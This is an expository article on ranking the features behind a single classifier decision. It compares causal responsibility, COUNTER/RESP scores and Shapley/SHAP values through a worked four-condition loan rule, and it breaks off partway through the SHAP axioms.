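# Causal responsibility and Shapley scores for ranking the features behind a classification

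## The problem of ranking the features behind one decision

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input. Banks use classifiers to decide on loan applications, and an applicant may want to know the reason for a decision. Applicants usually want to know which few items in their file mattered most, since a complete answer, consisting of the classifier and the whole application, would be of little use to them. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that names a single reason for refusing a loan, the number of inquiries into the customer's credit history over the past seven days. To pick out that item, the bank has to rank all the items in the file by importance. US lenders also have a legal reason to want a ranking, because they must disclose the principal reasons for a denial. More than four reasons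 are unlikely to help the applicant, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*. The 2026 amendments summarised in the Bureau's *12 CFR Part 1002* leave the duty to disclose in place.

An input to a classifier is a list of values, one for each of a fixed set of features such as age or credit score. The input whose classification someone wants explained is called the entity, and the label the classifier gives it is called the outcome. In the simplest case, there are only two possible outcomes, such as "accept" and "refuse".

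A local explanation covers one outcome for one entity. A global explanation describes the behaviour of the whole classifier, which a developer or an auditor might ask for. A global ranking does not answer the applicant's question, because a feature may affect thousands of other decisions but not the applicant's.

Methods also differ in how much someone must know about the classifier to explain its decisions. With black-box access, a person can submit any list of feature values and see the resulting label, but not how the classifier arrives at it. The scores of Bertossi and colleagues require only this access and a probability distribution that describes the population of customers, so they apply equally to a decision tree and a deep neural network. Researchers who want logical guarantees usually work from the classifier's internal structure. For example, *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?'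 Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the classifier is written as a set of logical formulas that an automated reasoner can process.

### A loan rule with four conditions

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, use a loan rule that is small enough to check by hand. It has four conditions:

- A: the applicant is over 20 years old.
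- P: the purpose of the loan is education.
- C: the applicant's credit score is above 700.
- B: the applicant's bank balance is above 50,000.

The bank accepts the application if (A and P) or C or B. The applicant is 30, wants the money for education, and has a credit score of 750 and a balance of 60,000. All four conditions hold, so the bank accepts. For convenience, the four conditions themselves are treated as the features, each with the value yes or no, which gives 16 possible inputs. The applicant is asking about an acceptance, but the question would have the same form after a refusal.

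One way to test whether a feature mattered is to change only that feature and see whether the outcome changes. If it does, the feature's value is a counterfactual cause of the outcome. None of this applicant's feature values is a counterfactual cause. If the credit score drops below 700, the balance is still enough for acceptance, and if the balance drops, the credit score is enough. Changing the age or the purpose affects neither the credit score nor the balance. All four tests end in "accept", so the method can't rank the features and gives each of them zero, the same as any item on the application form that the rule does not use. Bertossi and colleagues point out that such entities exist, and they handle them with a score that is calculated by changing other features first.

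Changing two features at a time does no better. The bank refuses only if C and B both fail and at least one of A and P fails too. Three of the 16 inputs fit that description:

| A | P | C | B | Features that differ from the applicant's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | no | A, C, B |
| yes | no | no | no | P, C, B |
| no | no | no | no | A, P, C, B |

The nearest refusals are thus three changes away. The single-feature test fails because the applicant has several grounds for acceptance, any one of which is enough. Strong applicants often qualify in more than one way, so any useful score has to handle such cases.

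### Changing a set and fixing a set

The remedy is to work with sets of features, and there are two basic things to do with a set.

To change a set S, hold every feature outside S at the entity's value and let the features in S take any values they can. The question is then whether some choice of values leads to a different outcome. To fix a set S, hold the features in S at the entity's values and let all the others vary. Here the question is whether every choice of values leads to the same outcome. In symbols, with x for the entity and f for the classifier:

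- S can change the outcome if there is an input y that agrees with x on every feature outside S and has f(y) ≠ f(x).
- S is sufficient for the outcome if f(y) = f(x) for every input y that agrees with x on S.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) connects changing features with the familiar principle of *ceteris paribus* (all other things being equal) and fixing features with *selectis paribus* (selected things being equal).

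A set of features S is sufficient, meaning that fixing S guarantees the outcome, exactly when no change to the features outside S can alter the outcome. If fixing S does not guarantee the outcome, some input agrees with the entity on S but gets a different label. That input differs from the entity only outside S, so changing those features can alter the outcome. The same reasoning in reverse proves the converse.

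The word "some" in the definition of changing matters once features have more than two values. With the original figures, changing the age from 30 to 25 has no effect on the outcome, because condition A fails only at an age of 20 or less. A set of features that can change the outcome therefore need not do so under every new assignment of values. Ignatiev and colleagues define a stricter notion, the conjunctive counterfactual explanation. It specifies new values for the changed features and any old values that must stay the same, and the outcome then differs from the original however the remaining features vary. In the loan example, setting A, C and B all to "no" is enough for a refusal, whatever the purpose of the loan. A yes-or-no feature has only one alternative value, so the difference between "can change" and "does change" mostly disappears when all features are of this kind.

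### Minimal sets and their duality

If a set of features S is sufficient for the outcome, so is every larger set that contains S. Likewise, if S can change the outcome, so can every larger set that contains it. For each property, it is therefore enough to know the minimal sets, which are those that lose the property when any feature is removed.

A minimal sufficient set is a sufficient set with no sufficient proper subset. Much of the literature calls it an abductive explanation, while some papers use "prime implicant explanation" or "sufficient reason". A minimal change set is a set that can change the outcome and has no proper subset that can. It is usually called a contrastive explanation. A minimal set need not have the fewest features possible. A set of five features can be minimal even if a set of one is too, provided that all five are needed.

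Biradar and colleagues list three minimal sufficient sets for the applicant: {A,P}, {C} and {B}. Each corresponds to one of the grounds for acceptance. The set {A,P} is minimal even though {C} is smaller, because neither age nor purpose is sufficient on its own.

The minimal change sets come from the table of refusals. Its first two rows give {A,B,C} and {P,B,C}. The last row gives the set of all four features, which is not minimal because it contains both of the other sets.

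Each of these two collections determines the other through hitting sets. A hitting set of a collection shares at least one member with every set in the collection, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a hitting set. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal change sets, and vice versa.

In the loan example, a set that hits {A,P}, {C} and {B} must contain B, C and at least one of A and P. The minimal change sets are therefore {A,B,C} and {P,B,C}. In the opposite direction, B alone hits both of these sets, and so does C. A hits only {A,B,C} and P hits only {P,B,C}, so a hitting set without B or C must contain both A and P. The minimal hitting sets are {B}, {C} and {A,P}, the three original sets.

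In the general proof, a set S of features is sufficient exactly when changing the features outside S cannot change the outcome. This holds exactly when no minimal change set lies wholly outside S, that is, when S contains at least one feature from every minimal change set. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the minimal change sets, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. Swapping the roles of the two collections proves the other half, that the minimal change sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets.

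Ignatiev and colleagues derive the same result from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults in systems. They combine the entity's feature values with the statement that the classifier gives some other outcome, which produces a contradiction. A minimal sufficient set is a group of values that is enough to maintain the contradiction, and a minimal change set is a group whose removal ends it. In both cases, no smaller group within the set has the same effect. Computer scientists already had many algorithms for finding and listing both kinds of set in contradictory formulas. The duality let researchers use these algorithms to explain classifiers, including, for the first time, to list all of an entity's minimal sufficient sets.

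### Irrelevant features

Some features belong to no minimal sufficient set. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues call these features irrelevant in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024). Using minimal change sets in the definition would pick out the same features, because a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal change set (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022). This follows because the sets of each kind are the minimal hitting sets of the other kind. Each feature in a minimal hitting set must be the only member that hits some set in the collection, since otherwise it could be removed, and so it belongs to that set too.

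All four features in the loan example are relevant, since each appears in {A,P}, {C} or {B}. Ignatiev and colleagues work through a case with an irrelevant feature, using a rule that gives 1 if (x1 and x2) or x3, and 0 otherwise. Their entity has x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 0, so the outcome is 0. In loan terms, a bank that does not look at balances refuses an applicant who is over 20, is not applying for education and has a poor credit score. The only minimal sufficient set is {x2, x3}, and the minimal change sets are {x2} and {x3}. Here, changing x2 or x3 alone is enough to change the outcome, and x1 is irrelevant because it appears in none of these sets.

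Irrelevance therefore depends on the entity. The rule does use x1, which is relevant for other entities. Even for this entity, x1 affects what the applicant could do next, because changing x2 can alter the outcome only because x1 equals 1, although x1 plays no part in keeping the refusal in place. The families of scores differ on whether such a feature should score exactly zero.

### From sets to a ranking

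Biradar and colleagues argue that the minimal sets do not answer the applicant's question, for two reasons. First, one minimal sufficient set tells the applicant too little. Someone who receives only {A,P} learns that age and purpose mattered, but not whether the credit score played any role or mattered more than age. Second, the complete list can be far too long to read. If a rule accepts anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, an applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 minimal sufficient sets, one for each group of 10 conditions. A ranking would reduce this list to one line, since the 20 conditions are interchangeable and all tie. Létoffé and colleagues describe the same gap in the logical methods, which for years found sets of features but offered no apparent way to measure each feature's relative importance.

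In the loan example, the sets suggest an order. The credit score is sufficient alone, while age is sufficient only together with purpose, and Biradar and colleagues think this arguably makes the credit score more relevant than age. The minimal change sets suggest the same order, since C and B belong to both of them, and A and P to one each. Turning this order into a score requires deciding whether a feature should score higher for belonging to a small set or for belonging to many sets, and whether it matters how common the alternative values are among real applicants. Different decisions lead to different rankings, and the proposals fall into four families.

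Causal responsibility scores a feature higher the fewer other features have to change before changing that feature alters the outcome. Shapley scores, from cooperative game theory, give a feature its average contribution to the classifier's expected output as the entity's features are added one at a time. A third family scores a feature by the minimal sufficient sets that contain it. The responsibility index, for example, uses the size of the smallest such set. The last family adds a causal model of the inputs, so that changing one feature also changes those that depend on it, just as losing a job would eventually reduce a bank balance.

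## Responsibility as the number of other changes needed

Researchers who score features by causal responsibility think an explanation should identify what made the difference to an outcome. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick, 2021) gives the example of a bank that approves a loan if the credit score is over 700 and the balance is over $3,000. The bank refuses an applicant with a score of 750 and a balance of $2,500. Raising the balance alone would get the loan approved, but changing the credit score alone would not, so the bank can give the low balance as the reason. Lawyers call this test for a counterfactual cause the "but-for" test.

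Under the but-for test, no feature is a reason for accepting the applicant who meets all four conditions A, P, C and B. Responsibility therefore counts how many other features must be changed before changing the feature in question reverses the decision. A feature that needs no other changes scores 1, and the score falls as the count rises. *Causes for Query Answers from Databases* (Bertossi and Salimi, 2016) likewise describes a cause as more responsible when it needs fewer others alongside it.

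### Three definitions of an actual cause

An actual cause is a cause of one particular event, such as a specific fire or refusal, rather than of fires or refusals in general. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential formal definition in *Causes and Explanations* (2001). They describe a situation with variables and structural equations, which determine the values of some variables from the values of others. The remaining variables are set from outside the model, and their values form the context. Replacing a variable's equation with a fixed value and solving the equations again shows what would have happened otherwise.

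In a standard test case, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw fails the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl apply the test under a contingency, here that Billy does not throw. The bottle then shatters only if Suzy throws. But the same method makes Billy's throw a cause too, under the contingency that Suzy does not throw, so a good definition has to allow the first contingency and exclude the second.

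Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three attempts. In all of them, the values of a set of variables X are an actual cause of an event if they meet three conditions:

- AC1: the variables in X really had those values, and the event really happened.
- AC2: X makes a difference to the event under a permitted contingency.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no proper subset of X would also meet the conditions.

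The definitions differ only in AC2:

- **Original (2001).** Divide the variables inside the model into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z. (a) New values for X and W together prevent the event. (b) If X returns to its actual values while W keeps its new ones, the event happens, even if any of the variables in Z are forced back to their actual values.
- **Updated (2005).** Part (a) is the same. Part (b) must also hold when only some of the variables in W take their new values.
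- **Modified (2015).** The contingency may only hold variables at their actual values. New values for X, with W held in this way, prevent the event. Part (b) is then automatically true.

To distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, Halpern and Pearl add variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it. If Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and we set "Billy's rock hits" back to its actual value of "no", the bottle survives. This violates part (b), so Billy's throw is not a cause. Under the modified definition, Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle survives when we hold "Billy's rock hits" at "no" and remove her throw.

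### What the definitions become for a classifier

Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, treat a classifier as a causal model with two layers, the features and the output. The features do not affect one another, and the model has no intermediate variables like "Billy's rock hits". Much of AC2 then has no effect. Forcing an untouched feature back to its actual value does nothing, since it already has that value, and the same goes for holding it there. For a single feature, this is what remains:

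| Definition | When the feature counts |
|---|---|
| Original | Some other features can take new values without altering the outcome, after which a change to this feature alters it |
| Updated | As above, and making only some of those other changes does not alter the outcome either |
| Modified | The feature belongs to a minimal change set |

The last row follows because there is nothing useful to hold fixed, so AC2 requires only that some new values for X change the outcome, and AC3 requires X to be minimal. The causes under the modified definition are therefore exactly the minimal change sets. Halpern calls each member of such a set "part of a cause".

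Every counterfactual cause is an actual cause under all three definitions. The modified definition is the strictest and the original the most permissive. Halpern illustrates the difference between the original and updated definitions with a rule of the form (A and B) or C. For example, a bank that ignores balances might accept an applicant if (A and P) or C. The applicant is over 20 (A) and has a good credit score (C), but does not want the loan for education (P). If the purpose changes to education and the credit score drops below 700, the bank still accepts, now because of age and purpose. Changing the age as well leads to a refusal, so age is an actual cause under the original definition. The updated definition rules out this contingency because the drop in credit score alone would have led to a refusal.

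In Halpern's story, A loads B's gun, B never shoots, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. It would be odd to call A's loading a cause of the death. In the loan version, age is an irrelevant feature because the only minimal change set is {C}.

For yes-or-no features, the updated and modified definitions select the same features. Dropping any unnecessary changes from a contingency that passes the updated test leaves features that, together with the feature being tested, form a minimal change set.

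When variables can take more than two values, the two definitions can disagree. Halpern discusses a lamp with three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, that is on if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, while B and C are both at −1. If B moves to 1, the lamp stays on because B now matches A, and moving A to 0 then turns it off. A is therefore a cause under the updated definition. A is not a cause under the modified definition because it belongs to no minimal change set: turning the lamp off requires moving B or C, and moving either one to 0 is enough by itself. The modified definition gives the more natural answer, since A matched neither of the other switches and so had nothing to do with the lamp being on.

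### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions divide features into causes and non-causes but do not rank them. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduced degrees of responsibility with the example of an election between Mr. B and Mr. G. If Mr. B wins 11–0, no single vote passes the but-for test. If five of his voters switch sides, he leads only 6–5, and he would lose if any one of his remaining voters also switched. Each of the 11 votes therefore becomes decisive after five other changes, which gives each voter a degree of responsibility of 1/(5+1) = 1/6. If Mr. B instead wins 6–5, each of his six voters has degree 1, and the five who voted for Mr. G have degree 0. In a 1001–0 win, each voter has degree 1/501.

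A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the cause. Variables that the contingency holds at their actual values do not count toward k. Something that is not a cause has degree 0.

Degrees can also separate situations that the original definition treats alike. Halpern describes a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and a dropped match. Under the original definition, both are causes whether either alone would have been enough or the fire needed both. Each has degree 1/2 if either was enough, because one makes a difference only when the other is absent, and degree 1 if the fire needed both.

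The degrees of responsibility of all the causes need not sum to 1. They sum to 11/6 after the 11–0 vote and to 6 after the 6–5 vote. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) uses these examples to warn that the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, although it lies between 0 and 1. Chockler and Halpern also define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the agent should expect to have, given what it believes before acting. If ten marksmen know that one of their rifles has a live bullet, but not which one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

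### From database rows to features

*The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) turns this theory into a simpler definition for databases. Someone who queries a database may want to know which rows are responsible for the answer, but a complex query over a large database can have very many candidates, so the paper ranks the rows by responsibility. The contingency is a set of rows to remove from the database, or add to it, so that the row in question immediately affects the answer.

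*Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (Bertossi, 2023) gives a small example. A list contains a, b and c, and a table links a to b, c to d, and b to itself. The query asks whether any link in the table connects two entries on the list, which may be the same entry. The links from a to b and from b to itself both do. If b is removed from the list, neither does and the answer changes, so b's entry on the list has responsibility 1. Removing the link from a to b changes the answer only if the link from b to itself is removed first, so the link from a to b has responsibility 1/2.

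For a classifier, changes to feature values replace deletions. A contingency set for a feature is a set of other features whose values can be changed without altering the outcome, but in such a way that then also changing the feature does alter it. The feature's responsibility is 1/(1+k), where k is the size of its smallest contingency set. If it has no contingency set, its responsibility is 0.

In *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, Bertossi (2026) works through a classifier with four yes-or-no features. The classifier labels the entity (1, 0, 0, 1) as 0.

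1. Changing the first feature gives (0, 0, 0, 1), which has label 1. The first feature's value is a counterfactual cause with responsibility 1.
2. Changing only the second feature leaves the label at 0.
3. Changing the third and fourth features gives (1, 0, 1, 0), and the label is still 0.
4. Changing the second feature as well gives (1, 1, 1, 0), which has label 1.

The third and fourth features therefore form a contingency set for the second. If no smaller contingency set exists, the second feature has responsibility 1/(1+2) = 1/3. Bertossi calls counterfactual causes strong and other causes weaker, because the others explain the outcome only in combination with other features. An analyst can also declare that some features may not change. If the third feature must be 0, it cannot belong to a contingency set, and the analyst has to look for a different contingency set for the second feature.

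This simplified definition matches the original version of AC2, since it only requires that all the contingency changes together leave the outcome unchanged. The stricter updated version would make no difference for the database query above, because an answer that still holds after several rows are removed also holds if only some of them are removed. With a classifier, making only some of the changes can alter the outcome, because one change can push towards a refusal and another can offset it, as in the example of the bank that ignores balances. The simplified definition gives age a responsibility of 1/3 in that example.

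Other formulations exclude such cases by using only minimal change sets. In *An ASP-Based Approach to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020), Bertossi divides 1 by the size of the smallest minimal change set that contains the feature. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick use the same formula, and *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) gets 1 divided by the size of the cause when it applies the modified definition to a model with only inputs and an output. Under these formulations, age would get a score of 0 at the bank that ignores balances. For the applicant who meets all four conditions, the two approaches give the same scores, because every change removes a ground for acceptance and none adds one.

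### Averaging over replacement values

The definition of responsibility so far requires only that some new value of a feature change the outcome. A feature with many possible values, such as place of birth, could therefore get the top score because of a single unusual value.

Bertossi and colleagues illustrate the problem with Alice, whose loan application a bank has refused. Among millions of earlier customers, a clerk finds one who matched Alice in everything except place of birth. That customer was born in Luxembourg and got the loan. Alice's place of birth is therefore a counterfactual cause with responsibility 1, but it is a poor explanation, because almost all the other customers who differed from her only in place of birth were also refused.

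Their COUNTER score averages over the population instead. Write the outcome to be explained as 1 and the other outcome as 0, so that f(x) = 1 for the entity x. For feature i,

COUNTER(x, i) = f(x) − E[f(y) | y agrees with x on every feature except i],

where E stands for the expected value when y comes from the population distribution. The score is the probability that a replacement value for feature i, drawn from that distribution, alters the outcome. If only a birth in Luxembourg would help Alice, and one comparable customer in 100,000 was born there, her place of birth scores 0.00001.

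COUNTER is zero for every feature of an entity that has no counterfactual cause. The RESP score adds contingencies to deal with this. Let Γ be a set of features other than i, let w be new values for them, and let x′ be the entity after those changes. The outcome must still be the same, so f(x′) = f(x). The score of feature i under this contingency is

RESP(x, i, Γ, w) = (f(x′) − E[f(y) | y agrees with x′ on every feature except i]) / (1 + |Γ|).

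The numerator is the COUNTER score of feature i for the changed entity, and the denominator is the same penalty as in responsibility. The final score comes from a search:

1. Start with no contingency changes. If COUNTER is above zero, it is the RESP score.
2. Otherwise, try every contingency set of one feature, with all the new values that leave the outcome unchanged.
3. If all of these give zero, move on to sets of two features, then three, and so on.
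4. Stop at the first size that gives a score above zero, and take the maximum over all sets of that size and all their new values.

In an example from Bertossi's 2023 survey, John, an 18-year-old plumber who lives in Harlem and earns 70K, cannot get a loan. The bank would still refuse him if he lived in Brooklyn, but would approve him if he also earned 80K. If no salary would get him a loan in Harlem, his salary can be scored by changing his location to Brooklyn, checking that the bank still refuses him, and then varying his salary across the population. If 30% of salaries would lead to approval, the score under this contingency is 0.3/2 = 0.15. If 40% would do so in another neighbourhood, where the bank would also refuse him at his present salary, the score there is 0.2. His salary's score is the maximum, 0.2, because one good contingency is enough to show that the salary matters.

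Averaging can reverse a ranking based on plain responsibility. Suppose that only one value of a feature changes the outcome without any other changes, and that 1% of the population has this value. The feature's responsibility is 1, but its RESP score is 0.01. Another feature might need one contingency change, after which half of its replacement values change the outcome. Its responsibility is 1/2 and its RESP score is 0.25, so it ranks above the first feature under RESP. The Luxembourg example requires this kind of reversal.

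The stopping rule also means that a feature's score can rise when the feature loses influence. Suppose the first feature would also alter the outcome for half of its replacement values after one contingency change. The search doesn't consider this case, because it stops once it finds the score of 0.01. If the developers changed the classifier so that the rare value no longer altered the outcome by itself, the search would continue and find 0.5/2 = 0.25, a score 25 times as high. RESP scores are therefore safest to compare between features that need the same number of contingency changes.

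### The four-way tie in the loan example

Both responsibility and RESP give the same score to all four features of the loan applicant:

| Feature | Smallest contingency sets | Responsibility | RESP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (age) | {C, B} | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| P (purpose) | {C, B} | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| C (credit score) | {A, B}, {P, B} | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| B (bank balance) | {A, C}, {P, C} | 1/3 | 1/6 |

If the credit score and balance both change to "no", the bank still accepts because of age and purpose, and changing either of those then leads to a refusal. For the credit score to matter, the balance and either age or purpose must change first. A refusal takes at least three changes, so one contingency change is never enough. Each feature therefore has responsibility 1/(1+2) = 1/3.

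The RESP values assume that each condition is independently "yes" or "no" with equal probability. Once the contingency is in place, a randomly drawn replacement value changes the outcome half the time, because the other half of the time it is the applicant's own "yes". The score is (1 − 1/2)/3 = 1/6. With other probabilities, the condition that the fewest people meet would rank first, so the choice of population distribution could break the tie. Bertossi and colleagues limit contingency sets to one feature in their experiments, and under that limit this applicant would get no explanation.

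There is a good case that the tie is correct. Chockler and Halpern suggest using responsibility to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If three states of a system each make a requirement true, each has degree 1/3, and the system can survive any two failures. The loan scores can be read in the same way. The acceptance would survive any two changes, and each of the four features could be one of the three changes that end it. Unlike the but-for test, responsibility distinguishes these features from items on the application form that the rule does not use.

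Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick explicitly require a feature's score to depend on the size of the smallest minimal change set that contains it. Smaller sets give higher scores, and sets of equal size give equal scores. This requirement implies the tie, because {A, B, C} and {P, B, C} both have three members.

However, the four features have unequal roles in the loan rule. The voters in the 11–0 election were interchangeable, so a tie was the only sensible result. The loan rule is equivalent to a vote in which C and B have two votes each, A and P have one each, and two votes secure the loan. Responsibility does not reflect this difference because it depends only on the number of features in the smallest set of changes.

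Other indices based on difference-making can recover the difference. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick also consider the Holler-Packel index, which in effect counts the minimal change sets that contain a feature and so ranks C and B above A and P. Their third index, Deegan-Packel, adds up 1 divided by the size of each of these sets, which gives 2/3 for C and B and 1/3 for A and P. Both indices also include a constant factor that does not affect the ranking. Responsibility correctly measures how many other changes each feature needs, but an applicant who wants to know which features mattered most has good reason to prefer one of the other two indices.

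Another objection, from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), is that holding all the features in a joint cause equally accountable ignores the context. How the classifier reached its decision is part of that context. Suppose the bank's program checks the credit score first and accepts the applicant immediately if the score is above 700. Otherwise, it checks the balance, and then age and purpose. This program gives every applicant the same label as the original rule.

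The model can also include a variable for each of the three grounds on which the program might accept. This applicant was accepted on credit, and the other two variables are "no". Under the modified definition, we can hold those two at "no" while lowering the credit score. No ground for acceptance then remains, so the credit score is a cause by itself. Its degree of responsibility is 1 on Chockler and Halpern's count, which ignores variables held at their actual values. The other three features get 0, for the same reason that Billy's throw does.

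Chockler and Halpern have doubts about contingencies of this kind because they can require something that contradicts the story, such as an accurate throw that misses. Here, the program would have to ignore a sufficient balance after the credit check had failed. If such contingencies are ruled out, Suzy's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2. The credit score's degree would fall back to 1/3, but the other features would stay at 0 and the tie would still be broken.

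The journal version of *Causes and Explanations* accepts that a causal claim holds only relative to a particular model, and that the same claim can be true in one model and false in a closely related one. Someone with only black-box access cannot tell whether the program stops after the credit check or evaluates all four conditions, and will get the four-way tie in both cases.

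## Shapley scores as average contributions to the expected output

A feature's responsibility depends only on its smallest contingency set, while its Shapley score averages its effect over every set of other features that could already be in place when it is added. Both approaches start from the observation that features act jointly. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) illustrate this in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* with the expression "1 OR 1", whose result stays certain if either value is hidden.

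Such cases are common in real data. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick examined a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people in their test, replacing any one feature's value at random had no influence on the prediction.

How much a feature adds depends on what the bank already knows. A good credit score decides the application if the bank knows nothing else about the applicant, but it adds nothing if the bank already knows that the balance is sufficient. Neither context is more correct than the other, so the Shapley approach averages over all possible contexts. It also requires the scores to add up to the quantity being explained, so each score is a share of that quantity. Responsibility scores do not have this property, since the loan applicant's four scores of 1/3 sum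 to 4/3.

### Cooperative games and the Shapley value

The method comes from cooperative game theory, where the problem is how to divide money that several people have earned together. A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a characteristic function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S of players, with v(∅) = 0. If player i joins coalition S, the player's marginal contribution is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

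Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, gives an example with three players. Player 1 earns 300 together with player 2, player 3 or both, and no other coalition earns anything. Suppose that the players arrive one at a time and each receives whatever their arrival adds. In four of the six possible orders, player 1 arrives second or third and adds 300. In the other two, player 1 arrives first and the next player adds 300. On average, player 1 receives 200 and the others receive 50 each. These averages are the players' Shapley values. In general,

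φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of v(players before i, together with i) − v(players before i).

Many orders have the same set S of players before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so we can also add up the contributions coalition by coalition:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. Datta and colleagues describe these weights as a two-step draw: choose a size from 0 to n − 1, with all sizes equally likely, and then choose a coalition of that size at random. Each size therefore has a total weight of 1/n, however many coalitions of that size there are.

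According to *Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025), the reason for using the Shapley formula is that no other formula satisfies a certain set of axioms. The random order of arrival is only a convenient way to remember the formula.

### The axioms and why they leave one answer

Lloyd Shapley published the theorem in 1953. Štrumbelj and Kononenko state it with four axioms for a rule that gives every player in every game a score:

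- **Efficiency.** The players' scores sum to v(N), the worth of all the players together.
- **Symmetry.** Two players get the same score if they make the same contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- **Dummy.** A player who never changes the worth of a coalition gets 0.
- **Additivity.** If one game is the sum of two others, each player's score in it is the sum of that player's scores in the other two.

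The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. The proof in Narahari's notes breaks every game into simple ones. Each non-empty coalition D defines a game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of D, and 0 otherwise. Players outside D are dummies and get 0, while players in D get equal scores because they are symmetric. Efficiency makes each of these equal scores 1/|D|. If coalitions containing D are worth λ instead of 1, the same argument gives each member of D a score of λ/|D|. Every game is a sum of such games in exactly one way, so additivity determines all its scores.

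For instance, the three-player example is the sum of a game worth 300 for {1,2}, a game worth 300 for {1,3} and a game worth −300 for {1,2,3}. The negative game corrects for counting the money twice when all three players are present. Player 1 gets 150 + 150 − 100 = 200, and players 2 and 3 get 150 − 100 = 50 each, as before.

Shapley originally combined efficiency and the dummy axiom into one axiom, and his symmetry axiom required scores to stay the same when the players are renamed. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that this requirement is stronger than the modern symmetry axiom. Suppose a coalition wins if it contains players 1 and 2, or players 3 and 4. Shapley's symmetry axiom requires players 1 and 3 to score the same, but the modern one does not compare them directly, because player 1 can complete a pair with player 2 and player 3 cannot. Bienvenu and colleagues adapted Shapley's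 proof to show that the weaker axiom is still enough for uniqueness.

Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend for classifiers. Datta and colleagues find it unintuitive there because it implies that multiplying the quantity being explained by a constant should multiply every feature's influence by the same constant. They prefer a later theorem that replaces additivity and the dummy axiom with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that if a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, its score must be at least as high in the first game. For example, if gender had a consistently larger effect on one of a person's two loan applications, it should score higher in the report on that application. Monotonicity is easier to accept, but the theorem leads to the same formula, so the scores are still additive.

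### Filling in the missing features

We score features by treating them as the players, where a coalition's worth depends on the classifier's output when only the features in that coalition are present. However, most classifiers need a value for every feature, so they cannot run on only some of them. In earlier work, Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a new classifier for each set of features. This requires the original training data and the learning algorithm, so someone with only black-box access cannot do it.

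Their 2010 paper keeps the original classifier and averages its output over the possible values of the missing features. With f(x) = 1 for the outcome to be explained, as before, the characteristic function is

v(S) = E[f(y) | y agrees with x on S] − E[f(y)].

The first term is the probability of the outcome for a random member of the population who shares the entity's values on S. The second is the baseline, the probability when no features are known. Subtracting the baseline makes the empty coalition worth 0 and does not affect any marginal contribution. The Shapley value of this game is the SHAP score.

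By efficiency, an entity's SHAP scores sum to f(x) − E[f(y)]. As Datta and colleagues note, this sum is the probability that a random member of the population gets a different outcome. Unless everyone gets the same outcome, the sum is positive, so at least one feature has a positive score. In this respect SHAP improves on the but-for test, which can give every feature a score of zero.

For "1 OR 1", Štrumbelj and Kononenko assume that each hidden value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected result is 3/4 before either value is revealed. Revealing either value raises it to 1, and revealing the other adds nothing. Each value contributes 1/4 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley score is the average, 1/8.

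Datta and colleagues compute Shapley scores by changing sets of features, whereas Štrumbelj and Kononenko fix them. In the changing game, a coalition's worth is the probability that the outcome changes when its features take random values and all the others keep the entity's values. The two methods give the same scores if they draw the same replacement values. When feature i joins a coalition S in the changing game, it contributes exactly as much as it does in the fixing game when it joins all the other features outside S. Those are the features that join after i in the changing game, so each joining order in one game matches the reversed order in the other, and the averages are equal.

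The name SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They consider explanations that approximate a classifier by a baseline plus one number for each feature that is present, and show that six existing methods have this form. They then impose three conditions:

- **Local accuracy:** with all the entity's features present, the numbers and the baseline must add up to the classifier's actual output.
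- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input must get 0.
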